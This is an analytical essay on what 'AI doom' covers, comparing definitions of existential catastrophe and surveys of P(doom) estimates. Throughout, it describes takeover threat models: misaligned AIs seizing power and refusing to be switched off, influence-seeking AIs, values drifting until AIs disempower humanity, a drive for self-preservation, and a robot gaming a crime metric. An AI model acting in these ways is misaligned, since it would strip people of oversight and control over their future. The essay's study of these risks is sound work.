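# The range of AI doom outcomes, and why the mildest are hard to define

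## What does "AI doom" cover?

"AI doom" is an informal name for the worst things that advanced artificial intelligence might do to humanity as a whole. Some people use it to mean that AI kills everyone. Others include futures in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI controls what happens in the world. Researchers, company heads and journalists often give a probability of doom, or P(doom), without saying which outcomes they mean. Nobody has observed any of these outcomes, so the probabilities are personal judgments based mostly on arguments.

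### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system would draft a contract, debug a program and design an experiment as well as professionals do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person or group of people in nearly every field.

Misaligned AI has aims that conflict with what its developers or users intended, but it need not be malicious. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The AI turns the whole solar system into a computer to get the answer, killing the person who asked and everyone else. The story is therefore also an example of extinction, the death of every human being.

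An AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, with or without killing people. For example, AI systems that run the power grids, the banks and most of the world's weapons could stop obeying orders, and nobody could switch them off. Shops and hospitals might stay open, but governments could do only what the systems allowed.

Disempowerment means that humanity as a whole loses the ability to decide its own future. A takeover would cause this suddenly, but it could also happen gradually, without any seizure of power, as people hand over tasks and decisions to AI. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord compared this position to that of chimpanzees, which are intelligent but live at the mercy of humans. A chimpanzee may live well in its forest, but people still decide whether the forest stays.

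Losing control of AI and dying from it are separate steps, and some researchers carefully distinguish them. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. He added that most people "could" die if that happened. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported the remark and described doom as a catch-all that also includes people using powerful AI as a weapon. The same terms don't fit that last case well, because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence could rule the world without any AI being misaligned.

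### Existential catastrophe

Much of this talk draws on the academic idea of existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. The idea goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which sorted risks by how many people they reach and by whether the victims can recover. An existential risk reaches all of humankind and is "terminal", a term Bostrom applied not only to death but also to a person's lifetime in prison or a people's permanent enslavement. He therefore defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

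A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable under Bostrom's scheme, because humanity could recover from it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the definition for setting the bar needlessly high. The chapter is right that mass suffering on a planetary scale can fall below that bar. Bostrom said that endurable risks may be very serious, but he wanted a category for losses that nobody could ever repair.

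Bostrom's 2002 list includes bad programming of a superintelligence in two categories. One is "bangs", sudden disasters that end intelligent life. The other is "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In the shriek, the AI takes over and carries out its faulty goals, but Bostrom's description does not require anyone to die. The concept of AI doom has covered both kinds of outcome from the beginning.

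Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the wording to cover premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". The paper also replaced the bangs and shrieks with four drier classes:

- **Human extinction**, before humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
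- **Permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never gets to that level.
- **Flawed realization**, in which humanity gets there in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
- **Subsequent ruination**, in which a good start at technological maturity later goes permanently wrong.

Disempowerment by AI fits most naturally under flawed realization. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. In another, there are vast numbers of very happy minds, but some other crucial ingredient is missing. Bostrom noted that extinction and stagnation can be defined in purely descriptive terms, whereas flawed realization requires a value judgment. So two people could agree on every fact about a future under AI rule and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

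In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and divided catastrophes by the kind of bad future that becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). In the interview with Fitch, Ord's example of collapse was a ruined environment that leaves people as foragers forever, and his example of dystopia was "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

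A comfortable life under AI rule is hard to classify in this scheme. People and civilisation still exist, and nobody is enslaved. It counts as a dystopia only for someone who thinks it has little value, and that judgement depends on what they compare it with.

### How a future without deaths can count

Bostrom's comparison is with everything humanity might have become. He calculated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. For the part of the universe that humanity's descendants could reach, the paper gives a lower bound of 10^34 years of biological human life, or roughly 10^32 lives of a century each. Writers on the subject call the reachable matter and energy the cosmic endowment.

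Now suppose that misaligned AIs keep the cosmic endowment for themselves and leave Earth to humanity, which lives there happily for the full billion years. Nobody dies early, but humanity gets only 10^16 of the 10^32 lives it could have had, or one ten-thousand-trillionth. If each possible life adds the same value regardless of when and where it occurs, this future is almost exactly as bad as immediate extinction. This comparison also assumes that people would otherwise have settled the stars and that whatever the AIs do with the rest of the universe is worthless.

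In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that the replacement of humans by another species or an AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacement had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Even replacement by an AI without feelings might not be a catastrophe if the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives. So the reasoning that makes a bloodless loss of power look catastrophic can, under different assumptions about the AIs, make the death of every human look acceptable.

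Totalists add up lives in this way, judging an outcome by the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On "person-affecting" views, very roughly, what matters is how things go for particular people, and those who never exist have lost nothing. Someone with such a view could consider the comfortable Earth a good outcome, perhaps better than today's world. They might worry far more about permanent tyranny or suffering on a huge scale.

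But people who reject totalism may still have reason to think it would be a great loss if AIs took nearly everything. Bostrom pointed out that with mature technology individual lives might have no fixed limit, and that the amount of life open to each person would then depend on the resources they controlled. People alive now could therefore lose an enormous amount. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams's view that the future of humanity is a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. On that view, drastically curtailing the project is a loss no matter how many people remain.

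Someone who cares mainly about people now alive can judge some outcomes more harshly than a totalist would. Bostrom observed that if a desirable future has to include as many of these people as possible, then a perfectly smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died before it happened.

### Greaves's choice points

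Greaves surveyed the rival definitions and marked the places where they come apart. One choice is whether to stop at extinction. Greaves thought this too narrow, given that a permanent world dictatorship might be about as bad, and used premature extinction as a yardstick instead: an existential catastrophe is an event at least close to that bad. (This works only for people who think that extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves acknowledged is controversial.)

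Then one has to say whether "bad" refers to how things turn out or to how they look in advance. If it refers to how they turn out, nobody can be sure at the time that a catastrophe has happened, because a takeover that looks permanent may collapse after a decade. Harmless acts can also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road might change which people are later born, and so lead by accident to a tyranny a century on. Greaves did not regard this as fatal, but preferred to define catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

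$$V_0 - V_C > \alpha\,(V_0 - V_X)$$

where V₀ is the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C is its expected value if C happens, and V_X is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. The fraction α says how large a loss has to be. Greaves suggested 90%, and thought 50% reasonable too.

Whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on the reader's values and choice of α, as an example with invented numbers shows. If extinction is worth 0 and present prospects are worth 100, a totalist might value the comfortable Earth under AI rule at almost 0, which makes it a catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. Someone who cares more about how well people live might value it at 40. The loss is then 60, which is a catastrophe if α is 50% and something less if α is 90%.

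Bostrom and Ord wrote of lost "potential", and Greaves asked what that could mean. It could mean the value of the best future still possible. In one of Greaves's cases, a global dictatorship has about a 1% chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so by this definition no potential has been lost, but the dictatorship surely ought to count as a loss. The same would be true of people under AI rule with a slim hope of regaining control. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, but this leaves out cases where the problem is that humanity won't act wisely. Greaves concluded that the workable notion of potential amounts to expected value.

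Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and Greaves tested which kind to use with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world with AI that makes it impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. If the truth later leaks out, prospects will look far worse, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the leak only revealed it. To get this result, Greaves used the probabilities that the available evidence supports and considered only what the event itself would cause, not what news of it would reveal. Objective chances would give the same answer but would require saying which theory of the world supplies them. The case bears directly on disempowerment, because people could lose control of their future without noticing.

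The remaining choice is whether the loss must be permanent. If a sadist created and tortured an astronomical number of people this century, and life then returned to normal, this could destroy as much expected value as extinction would. Greaves's preferred definition excludes this case by requiring a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity.

### Three levels, and one number for all of them

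In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, offered a simpler scale with three levels, which are eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. For Nesov, eutopia requires that biological humans have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings if they choose, with no fixed limit on how much they can matter in the long run. A world where AIs let a few former humans grow into "purely ornamental roles" counts as disempowerment, however pleasant it may be. Plenty of people would not ask for as much as Nesov's eutopia requires, and Nesov noted that many already feel powerless but still feel fine.

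The middle level, disempowerment, causes most of the confusion because some people assume it leads to extinction, while others imagine a future that is rather good to live in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts extinction. Nesov thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still hold if AIs cared about humanity just enough to preserve it, but would then support a prediction of disempowerment instead. Showing only that AIs would probably spare people doesn't answer someone who considers disempowerment a similarly serious problem. Nesov would still keep a separate category for extinction, since not everyone thinks disempowerment is bad or avoidable.

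People use P(doom), the probability of AI doom, for outcomes of differing severity. The programmer Tim Tyler apparently coined the term in a LessWrong comment in 2009. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views. The figures Axios gathered that week do not all measure the same thing. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might or might not involve deaths. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* took the term to mean that a superintelligence kills all humans in the coming decades.

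Isaac King (2024) also points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that a p(doom) figure may cover five years or two hundred, and may or may not assume that somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. Some people include nuclear war and climate change. A reader of the post added on the Effective Altruism Forum that the figure leaves open what anyone does about the risk, as though the probability were fixed.

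The vagueness is a practical problem because "doom" can mean an AI taking people apart for raw materials or a slow drift into agreeable irrelevance. These outcomes call for different precautions, and there is no reason to think they are equally likely. Christiano, commenting under King's post, advised naming the specific event, such as human extinction or AI takeover. In the same discussion, Nesov described how two people could appear to disagree only because they define doom differently. One gives a P(doom) of 90% and means disempowerment, while the other says 5% and means extinction, but privately thinks disempowerment is 95% likely.

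People can just as easily seem to agree when they don't. Suppose Maria and Tom both put P(doom) at 20%. Maria means that AI kills everyone. She gives another 50% to a future in which people survive under the rule of AIs, but she doesn't call that doom because she considers it tolerable. Tom means any future in which AIs end up in charge, and he puts extinction at only 1%. Maria therefore thinks extinction is twenty times as likely as Tom does, and she gives people a 30% chance of staying in charge, compared with his 80%.

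## What have the large surveys asked, and what does their wording leave out?

The main question about disaster in the largest survey of AI researchers asks for a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Maria and Tom would probably both answer 20% here too, and still mean different things by it.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran this survey in October 2023, after similar ones in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference, and wrote to about 18,500 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate.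 People who worry about AI might be keener to answer, so the invitation described the topic only vaguely. The team also checked whether people who didn't reply differed from those who did, and found nothing that would change the results much. Studies from March and November 2026 still use the 2023 survey for comparison.

### Five grades of outcome

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five grades of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of the last.

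The median, or middle, answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. The mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures, with one respondent in ten putting it at 25% or more. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. Many respondents evidently expect AI to turn out either very well or very badly, but are unsure which.

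The mean for "extremely bad" had been 14% in 2022, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two venues to six, which could have brought in less worried respondents. But where the team checked, respondents from the two original venues answered much like everyone else.

These grades measure how good a future is but don't specify what happens in it. Someone who expects AIs to run the world while people live comfortably could give that future almost any of the five grades.

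### Death and loss of power in one number

Nearly all respondents also answered one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The questions differed in the cause and time frame of this outcome.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents in 2023 | Median | Mean | Median and mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
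| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |

The results barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The 2022 samples were small, at 149 and 162 people. In 2023, 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a probability of at least 10%.

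These answers are inconsistent, however. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, since people could also use obedient AI to kill or enslave everyone. Disaster through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet its mean estimate is 3.2 points higher and its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so chance might explain some of this, but the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error and the same thing happened in 2022. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which an added detail makes a story less probable but easier to believe.

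None of the three wordings separates death from loss of power. (A far smaller 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did ask about separate scenarios.) The word "similarly" also leaves respondents to decide when disempowerment is as bad as extinction. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 2% and the chance of a comfortable life under AI rule at 30%. Depending on her values, the same forecast could lead her to answer 32%, if she thinks losing the cosmic endowment is nearly as bad as extinction, or 2%, if she cares mainly about how well people live.

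Grace and colleagues came closest to asking about power alone when they asked how likely it is that some AI systems will have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one trait, "take actions to attain power". But an AI that tries to gain power may fail, so this result is weak evidence of how likely a takeover is.

Retellings tend to drop the disempowerment half of the question. Grace and colleagues put these results under a heading that mentions only extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a number the researchers had not given.

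### What did people mean by "extremely bad"?

Grace and colleagues noticed that the medians in the table are close to the 5% for "extremely bad" in the five-grade question. They suggested that most of the "extremely bad" answers referred to extinction or similar disempowerment rather than a lesser disaster.

The means don't support this very well. If everyone regards extinction and similarly severe disempowerment as extremely bad, then an extremely bad outcome must be at least as likely as those two combined, since that grade also includes other disasters. But the mean for an extremely bad outcome is 9%, against 16.2% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The five-grade question even assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should make an AI disaster more likely.

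Some respondents may have put certain kinds of disempowerment in a milder grade because they don't find them extremely bad. The layout of the questions may also be responsible, since people who divide 100% among five grades may leave less for the last one than people who see a question about extinction by itself. How much each explanation contributes can't be determined from the published totals. But nearly everyone answered both kinds of question and the data are public, so a person-by-person comparison could at least show who gave "extremely bad" a lower probability than extinction or disempowerment.

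Even if Grace and colleagues are right, their inference combines extinction and disempowerment, so we can't tell from it how much of the 5% is extinction.

### Thresholds set by deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the word "disempowerment" in its 2022 forecasting tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

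The tournament report, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, so a few thousand survivors would still count. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median expert gave 12%. The experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at roughly a tenth of that.

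Thresholds like these are useful because people who disagree about what makes life worth living can still agree on a count of the dead. But they don't measure who holds power. A takeover in which nobody died would therefore not qualify as a catastrophe, while a war fought with AI-designed weapons that killed a billion people would qualify even if the survivors governed themselves afterwards.

The median AI researcher gave 5% to extinction or disempowerment, and the median tournament expert gave 3% to extinction. The two-point difference doesn't measure the probability of disempowerment without extinction, because the groups were different, the questions were laid out differently, and medians can't be subtracted this way even within a single group.

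The institute later widened the range of outcomes in a study of people worried about AI and sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a gap of about 20 percentage points between the two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, and neither group moved much towards the other. They were far closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which counted major falls in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Because the paper's broader question also covered a longer period, it's hard to say whether the added harms or the extra time explains the smaller gap.

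This broader question could include some outcomes in which people survive, but it covers misery and leaves out loss of power. If AIs ruled the world and treated people well, and people said so, none of the outcomes on the list would have happened.

Track records so far also don't help in choosing between the superforecasters' 2% and the experts' 12%. *Assessing near-term accuracy* scored the tournament's participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

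### A scale with ten kinds of harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to put deaths, financial losses and political harm on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study covered 24 AI risks, and 272 experts from 37 countries took part over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

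The experts had a table that defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harm could be more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy, authoritarian rule that nobody can undo, or a total surveillance state. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level if no government or company did anything further about AI. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

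These numbers are much higher than the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which were between 0.01% and 0.35%. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, while theirs was one million. An expert in the Delphi study could also rate an outcome "catastrophic" without imagining any deaths, for instance a wave of cybercrime that costs $100 billion. The levels may not be equally severe across kinds of harm, either. The researchers wondered whether permanent authoritarian rule is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

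No column covers humanity's loss of control over its own future. Suppose again that AIs run the world and people live well. Nobody gets hurt, nothing is destroyed and nobody loses money, so an expert would rate most columns "negligible". The expert might rate the column for democratic norms "catastrophic", but only if they think of rule by AIs as a kind of authoritarian rule, so the same future could be rated at either end of the scale.

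Saeri and colleagues faced a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems, which had no column either. Several experts complained that they couldn't translate it into the scale, and the researchers left those ratings out of the main charts but kept the ratings for loss of human agency.

Of the 24 risks, "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is the closest to disempowerment. Its definition covers people handing key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. The possible results it lists are mostly harms to individuals, such as feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life or becoming mentally weaker. It doesn't cover whether humanity as a whole could take its decisions back. AIs that seek power for themselves fall under a separate entry, on AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

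Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. It also missed the top five when the experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list, chosen by 27% of the experts. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency, more than for nearly any other risk, so its low ranking wasn't due to a lack of people who knew the subject.

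This is weak evidence that experts find disempowerment mild or unlikely. A gradual loss of control might take longer than five years, and the severity table hardly describes it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture security disasters than slow social change on the survey's scale.

### How far wording can move an answer

The AI Impacts results varied greatly with the form of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could do every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The answer format also affected the forecasts. People who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for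 a given year put it 34 years away.

Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect among college graduates, in a study that Grace and colleagues cite as a warning. Two ways of asking about the existential risk from AI produced estimates that differed by a factor of almost a million, roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million. The graduates who saw example odds of rare events gave the much lower estimates.

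This may be because few people have a feel for very small probabilities, and 1% or 5% looks like a modest answer on a form that asks for a percentage. If the form first mentions, say, the odds of dying from a lightning strike, people see that "very unlikely" can mean one in millions. The lower answer isn't necessarily better, since the examples may lower people's answers too much, just as the percentage format raises them.

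Grace and colleagues thought their respondents would probably be harder to sway, because they know AI and are used to numbers. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment (9%) than those who had thought about it little (5%), so more reflection seems unlikely to make the estimates fall sharply. But the researchers noted that some people may have thought about the issue more because they were worried.

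All this makes the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10% look rather small.

Some of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted objected to the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. Van Erven also found it unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would arrive, and worried that such vague ideas distract from harms that are happening now.

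Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She said the question need not crowd out other research but deserves "at least one survey".

Van Erven is right that the general question is vague, but specifying a mechanism might not have made the answers more sober. The version that named loss of control gave at least an outline of one, and its median was twice as high. A clearer description of the outcome would have been more useful. Grace's reply is reasonable up to a point, because the poll does show that many researchers take the danger seriously. But since the question joins two dangers with "or", the results can't show which one they take seriously.

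Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part. He objected that some questions require people to assume high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. This objection applies to the five-grade question, but not to the three about extinction or disempowerment, which mention only future AI. He also doubted that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before they answer, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into work on AI risk.

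### The same words for new respondents

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The audience was asked a version of the AI Impacts question before and after the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 people who responded both times, about half of the audience. Their median answer rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%.

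These numbers are far higher than the AI researchers' 5%, but the question was different. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone who expects governments to act could give a high answer here and a low one to AI Impacts. The audience also chose among seven ranges, which were skewed towards high answers: the lowest was "under 5%", and five started at 20% or above. They had also come to hear about a book with a title about everyone dying. Kestin and Soares mention all of these differences except the skew of the ranges. Given these differences, the gap doesn't show that opinion has changed since 2023.

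The change during the evening is more informative, because the question stayed the same. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them. A group of ten is too small to show much about experts, and newcomers may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The answers also don't show which outcome worried the newcomers more than before, because the talk warned of extinction but the question also included disempowerment.

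Eight months later, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, five times at each setting. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher answers, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7% at the cheapest end to about 13% at the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's estimate but raised the upper limit of the range it gave.

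This is quite reliable evidence of what language models answered when asked this question in English in early November 2026, but very weak evidence about the risk itself. The models probably learned from much of the same text, possibly including the AI Impacts results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Their answers are therefore nothing like 241 independent opinions. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people, which matters if people ask a chatbot how worried they should be.

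Kauk also made each model choose the most likely cause, and 88% of the choices were loss of control over AI. That describes how the disaster starts, but the models did not have to say whether anyone would be alive at the end. The four causes were listed in the same prompt as the probability question, so they may have influenced the estimates. Kauk suggests testing other wordings. Asking separately about extinction and about survival without power would be an easy first step, though the answers would still only show how language models divide the 10%.

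### Why do the experts disagree?

Human researchers disagree partly because they picture AI itself differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

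Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains part of the disagreement. Only 21% of the experts had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different aims would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain control. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

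The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People may just as easily read the literature because they are already worried. About a tenth of the sample were professional safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and they would produce some correlation by themselves. Field also had participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and it hardly changed their views. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the text might have had a larger effect, though a few paragraphs can't teach someone a whole subject.

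Field's questionnaire also leaves the outcome open. It asked participants whether people overstate "catastrophic risks from advanced AI" without specifying which catastrophes counted, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Participants who expect extinction could have given the same answers as those worried about other harms, and the comments show that they had different harms in mind. One participant said people wrongly expect the danger to come from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically than about an "evil AI destroying humanity".

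## How have researchers listed the possible scenarios?

Several researchers have tried to list and sort the AI disasters that people have in mind. Some sort them by cause, some by who kills whom, and some by the kind of world that follows. Some lists have several entries for futures in which people survive but hold no power, while others have none.

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, posted a "modal tale" of doom, meaning the version that seemed most likely. In it, AI systems gradually get better at almost everything. Within one to ten years, AI and robots' share of economic output rises from 10% to nearly 100%, and growth speeds up at least tenfold. People retire because their work is no longer worth much. They keep their official titles but leave the decisions to AIs, and at first almost all the AIs are content to work for people. Then the AIs' values drift until they decide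 to follow their own rules. Humanity ends up disempowered or extinct, perhaps within years of the first AGI.

In this scenario, no AI deceives anyone, and the AIs start out almost perfectly aligned. Barnett thought it somewhat likely but gave it no more than an even chance, mainly because people could ask AI to foresee the drift and help prevent it. One reader objected that AIs that still wanted to serve people would have good reason to guard against drift themselves. The scenario is only an informed guess, but it is a useful test because its last step leaves open whether anyone survives. Barnett worried much less about disempowerment than about extinction, but still didn't want humanity to live like a pet in a zoo.

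### Sorting by cause

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The results came out in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the one that happened:

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. This scenario comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.
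- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future. An example in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* is a robot policeman that lowers the crime rate by making crimes hard to report.
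- **War.** Developments in AI help to bring about a catastrophic war between humans.
- **Misuse.** Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The scenarios about influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. (Christiano has since given separate probabilities for losing control and for dying.)

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied widely despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. But respondents were not split into camps that were each certain of a different option. An even split into six such camps would have put the average answer about 28 points from the mean, whereas the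 actual distance was between 9 and 18 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

All these figures are probabilities given that an AI catastrophe has happened. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median respondent put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. A researcher who puts it at 10%, and gives easy-to-measure goals a 12% share of that, thinks the scenario has a 1.2% chance overall.

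This survey included mild outcomes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Their definition explicitly included cases where people survive but use AI so poorly that humanity falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader pointed out that it also covers an odd case, in which nobody has built AGI by 2050 and civilisation is then ruined by a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented. The researchers had meant to include such cases, but doubted that many respondents thought of them.

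The list included outcomes in which people survive, but not as a separate category. The superintelligence scenario doesn't require anyone to die. The scenario about influence-seeking AIs covers either extinction or loss of influence, as the AI Impacts question does. Misuse could mean a plague or a dictatorship that uses AI to crush all dissent forever. Only the scenario about easy-to-measure goals is mainly about people who live on, and the words "some influence" leave unclear how much they have lost. The published medians therefore can't be used to calculate the probability that people survive without power.

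Barnett's story fits none of the five scenarios well. It has no single hostile AI, the AIs don't seek influence at first, nobody starts a war or misuses anything, and the drift in values doesn't come from problems with measurement. A respondent could have classed it under influence-seeking AIs because the endings match, but "other" is the more natural choice.

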